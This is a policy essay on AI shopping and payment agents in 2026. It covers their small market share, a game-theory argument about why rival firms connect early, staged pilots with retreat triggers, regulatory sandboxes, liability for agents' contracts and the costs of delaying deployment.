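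Agents account for only a small share of online spending. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.04% of the $48.6 billion Americans spent online from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Stripe handles only part of the market, but *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* (2026) also cites low estimates of agents' overall share: under 0.5% from the payment company Adyen and about 0.4% from the consultancy Bain.

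Buying by agents has grown very fast from almost nothing. Stripe's weekly agent volume rose nearly 100-fold after early September. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders on the company's network as in the 2025 peak season. Only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol. The rest went through ordinary checkouts, where a shop may not know that the buyer is an agent and has no standard way to ask what the agent's principal approved.

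Most of these agents buy from websites, not from other agents. Blockchain payments may be closer to trade between machines. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million, or about five cents each. The count doesn't show how many of the sellers were agents.

The agents also don't shop very well yet. In autumn 2026, Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

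### Why firms connect early

Tomašev and colleagues expect a permeable economy to arise by default because nobody can choose anything else. Each firm decides only whether to connect to agents itself, not how connected the whole economy becomes. This is a collective action problem, since everyone may prefer a different outcome but nobody can bring it about alone.

Suppose two rival retailers each make $10 million in profit a year. A retailer that connects to shopping agents takes $5 million of profit from a rival that hasn't. But the agents are still easy to fool, and fraud and price swings spread from one shop to the other, so each retailer loses $2 million for every connection. The table gives the first retailer's profit, then the second's, in millions of dollars.

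| | Second firm waits | Second firm connects |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm waits** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **First firm connects** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

Each firm makes $3 million more by connecting, whatever the other does. So both connect and make $6 million each, though they would have made $10 million each if both had waited.

Making firms pay for the harm they cause would not be enough. A firm that had to compensate its rival for the $2 million of fraud would still gain $1 million by connecting, because most of its gain is business taken from the rival, which compensation for fraud doesn't cover. The firms need a rule that binds them both, such as a common start date or a penalty of more than $3 million for connecting early. A regulator is better placed to set the date, because the firms might face scrutiny from competition authorities if they agreed between themselves to wait.

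The table leaves out the effect on customers. When both firms connect, each is worse off and together they lose $8 million, but connecting is still better overall if customers gain more than that.

Real retailers talk much like the firms in the table. According to Wahba, Target's chief executive told analysts that agents account for only a small amount of sales but that it is important to be "at the forefront". Bain found that AI assistants bring in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Retailers may be investing because they fear falling behind, or because they expect the traffic to grow.

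Some large firms have instead kept outside agents out. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. So a permeable economy is not inevitable, but these firms face different payoffs. Few people will change bank because their agent can't log in. If only $1 million of business were at stake instead of $5 million, connecting would leave a firm $1 million worse off, and it would wait. Amazon's payoff could change if shoppers came to rely on agents, which could take their business to another site.

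### Opening a market in stages

Tomašev and colleagues want gradual rollouts, beginning with supervised pilots. They suggest pilots in which agents manage a university campus's energy grid, run a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles, or allocate water in a farming district. They don't specify the stages of a rollout. A sensible approach is to start with channels whose effects people can undo, and to write down in advance what would justify moving forward or back.

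On the campus, each building's agent might trade the right to use electricity at busy hours. The thresholds in this schedule are invented.

| What opens | Limit | Result that permits the next stage | Trigger for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; agents trade play credits on last year's meter readings | Sealed | Lower peak demand than the existing system in 95 of 100 market runs | None needed |
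| Information: live weather and prices come in | Engineers see the trades but do not carry them out | 60 days without a trade that would have cut power to a laboratory | Any such trade |
| Equipment: agents shift car charging and battery use | 5% of campus demand | Lower peaks over 90 days than on similar days without agents | A jump in demand of more than 3% within a minute |
| Money: trades change buildings' bills | $200 a building each month | A year in which no building hits the limit three months running | One agent takes over half the gains |
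| People: outside firms' agents buy spare battery power | $1,000 a day | Yearly review before any higher limit | Losses of $1,000 in a day |

The university can retreat to the previous stage only if the old system still works, so it has to keep its existing controls running and keep engineers who know how to use them. Before it opens anything, it also has to decide what will trigger a retreat, because people who have come to depend on a market will find reasons to excuse its first failure.

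The three pilots would produce evidence at very different speeds. A campus holds a new market every day, so a year gives hundreds of runs, although neighbouring days are too similar to count as fully independent. A delivery fleet is also quick to study, since a city could alternate daily between agents and its usual dispatcher. But an irrigation market may get only one full run a year, because each run takes a growing season.

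Mistakes with water also last longer than delivery mistakes, because a misdirected van can go out again the next day but a refund won't revive a dead crop. A water district should therefore spend longer in simulation and then let farmers trade only a small share of their allocation, perhaps 5%. Irrigation may be one of the high-risk sectors that Tomašev and colleagues think may need sealed tests first, even though it seems less dangerous than robot vehicles.

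Another advantage of the campus is that the university owns every building and can decide when they all connect. That removes the collective action problem, so a successful campus pilot would provide little evidence about how to solve it among rival firms.

Companies already use some of these limits. In November 2026, the Indian payment company Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet with a budget and rules for users' agents. For now, agents can only pay bills with it, according to *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put AI at the core* (Kawale, 2026). The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026) describes a business account whose owner decides whether an agent may only read information or also move money, and which payments need approval. JPMorgan lets outside services read balances with the customer's permission but not move money, and it has given no timeline for going further.

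A limit is part of a staged opening only if someone specifies the conditions for raising it. For example, a wallet company could keep asking users to approve each purchase until agents got, say, 95% of the trips right on a test like Visa's, instead of 57%.

### What regulatory sandboxes have tested

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done the most visible work on agent payments of any regulator. *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (FCA, 2026) reports that 37% of applications to the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. A separate programme, AI Live Testing, lets firms try AI products on real customers. Its second group of eight firms began in April 2026, and the uses they are testing include agentic payments (FCA, 2026).

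GoCardless collects bank payments for businesses. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes an agent that answers donors' questions in a chat and sets up a regular donation to the food-bank charity Trussell. The donor then confirms the donation in an ordinary checkout inside the chat. The agent went live in September with real money, but a person made the final decision, and there was no other agent to bargain with.

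The FCA also runs a Supercharged Sandbox, where firms experiment at an earlier stage. Its second group has 21 organisations, and the FCA lists safer agent-led payments and commerce among their projects.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act but remains liable for damage to other people. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority opened a Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. It pairs companies that use AI with specialist testers and covers risks including data leaks and prompt injection.

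None of these programmes appears to have tested a market in which agents trade with one another. They are mostly set up for one company with one product, so they would miss failures that arise only when agents interact. A regulator looking for such failures would have to admit buyers and sellers together. The FCA has already done something similar for stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. It brought together several firms that planned to issue them and tested how its proposed rules would work.

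The FCA plans more rules for agents, in a framework covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how they execute transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it told firms that some agents may need its authorisation. It is mainly concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest quickly and on a large scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

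### Who is liable for an agent's contract?

In the United States, it is fairly settled that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows this, so a hotel can't escape a booking just because software made it. The law is much less clear about an agent that misunderstood its principal, exceeded its budget or was tricked.

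The best-known recent case leaves this question open. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that would have kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. But the case concerned computer-access law, and the court left room for claims based on contract or negligence. The result also depended on Perplexity's agent working through the user's own browser, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, so it might be different for an agent that runs on its maker's servers.

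Meanwhile, companies are writing terms that make customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan's will do much the same from January 2027. Target has a similar rule for purchases. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that such terms don't automatically override federal consumer protection, which may cover some unauthorised transfers. Under such terms, if an agent with a $300 limit books a $400 room, the bank will probably say the customer owes $400. It is unclear whether the customer can recover the extra $100 from the agent's maker.

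Blame is harder still to assign when many agents cause a loss together. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a company, so that victims would not have to find the one agent at fault. But unlike a company, a group of agents has no assets to pay damages with unless someone requires it to hold some. A sandbox operator could require a deposit from every owner, but no one has the authority to do this in an open market.

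### The case against requiring trials

Delaying open deployment also delays its possible benefits. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi and colleagues, argues that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which include the effort of finding a trading partner, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. Bank deposits illustrate the possible gain. The economist Torsten Slok says checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 out of a household's checking account and into one of these alternatives would earn the household another $320 to $490 a year. Customers miss that gain if their bank keeps agents out.

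Very small trades depend on agents even more. At $18 an hour, ten seconds of a person's attention costs five cents, as much as the average agent payment on a blockchain. If a trial required a person to approve each of those payments, the trades would stop.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. If it lasts $t$ months, costs $B$ a month in lost gains, and lowers the probability of a crisis costing $L$ by $\Delta p$, it pays for itself when

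$$\Delta p \times L > B \times t.$$

If a six-month trial costs $10 million a month and a crisis would cost $5 billion (both figures are invented), the trial has to lower the probability of a crisis by more than 1.2 percentage points to be worth its cost. Nobody can estimate this reduction, $\Delta p$, with any confidence, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about it.

The market's small size favours testing now. Even if agents had saved shoppers 10% on all of Stripe's $20 million, delaying those purchases would have cost only $2 million. An accident would also do little damage at this size, so a cap on volume makes more sense than a ban. But the market can grow 100-fold in three months, so the cap would have to be in place before that growth, and no single authority controls enough of the market to impose one.

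Critics of controlled markets also worry about who controls them. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild et al., 2025) contrasts an open web of agents with walled gardens, where a platform decides which agents may deal with each other. Although better language models let agents talk about anything, agents can talk to anyone only if the market's rules allow it. A sandbox operator who chooses which agents to admit could easily end up running a walled garden.

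Outside sandboxes, some companies already favour their own agents over outside ones. Amazon keeps out rivals' agents while building its own. It argues that outside services should respect a retailer's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do. Banks have a security problem, since an agent with a customer's password looks like the customer. But one estimate puts the cost to banks of agents moving deposits elsewhere at $47 billion a year, so banks would have a reason to keep agents out even if the agents were safe. Citi makes customers responsible for what outside agents do but adds no such liability for its own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. A cautious customer will therefore choose the bank's agent even if an outside agent is better.

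Tomašev and colleagues share this worry and recommend open standards, so that any company's agents can find each other and trade. Standards can also make it unnecessary to block agents completely. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. This lets a shop recognise an agent and limit what it does. However, whoever runs the register decides who gets in. An operator would have less power to abuse, and less reason to abuse it, if it published its admission rules, allowed appeals and didn't trade in its own market.

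The last objection is that passing a trial may make agents seem safer than they are. GoCardless writes that the FCA programme "validated" its belief that bank payments are the best kind for agents. But GoCardless sells bank payments, a person confirmed each donation in its trial, and the FCA won't publish its evaluation until early 2027. A customer who reads only that the product went through a regulator's testing could easily conclude that the regulator had approved agents that spend unsupervised.

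Trials also go out of date as new models replace the ones tested, and the FCA's evaluation will appear about a year after testing began. A pass should therefore specify the model, channel and spending limit it covers, and expire when any of them changes. Repeating the simulated stages is cheap compared with a 90-day trial on real equipment, so a regulator could require the simulated stages for every new model and repeat the trial only if the simulation revealed something new.
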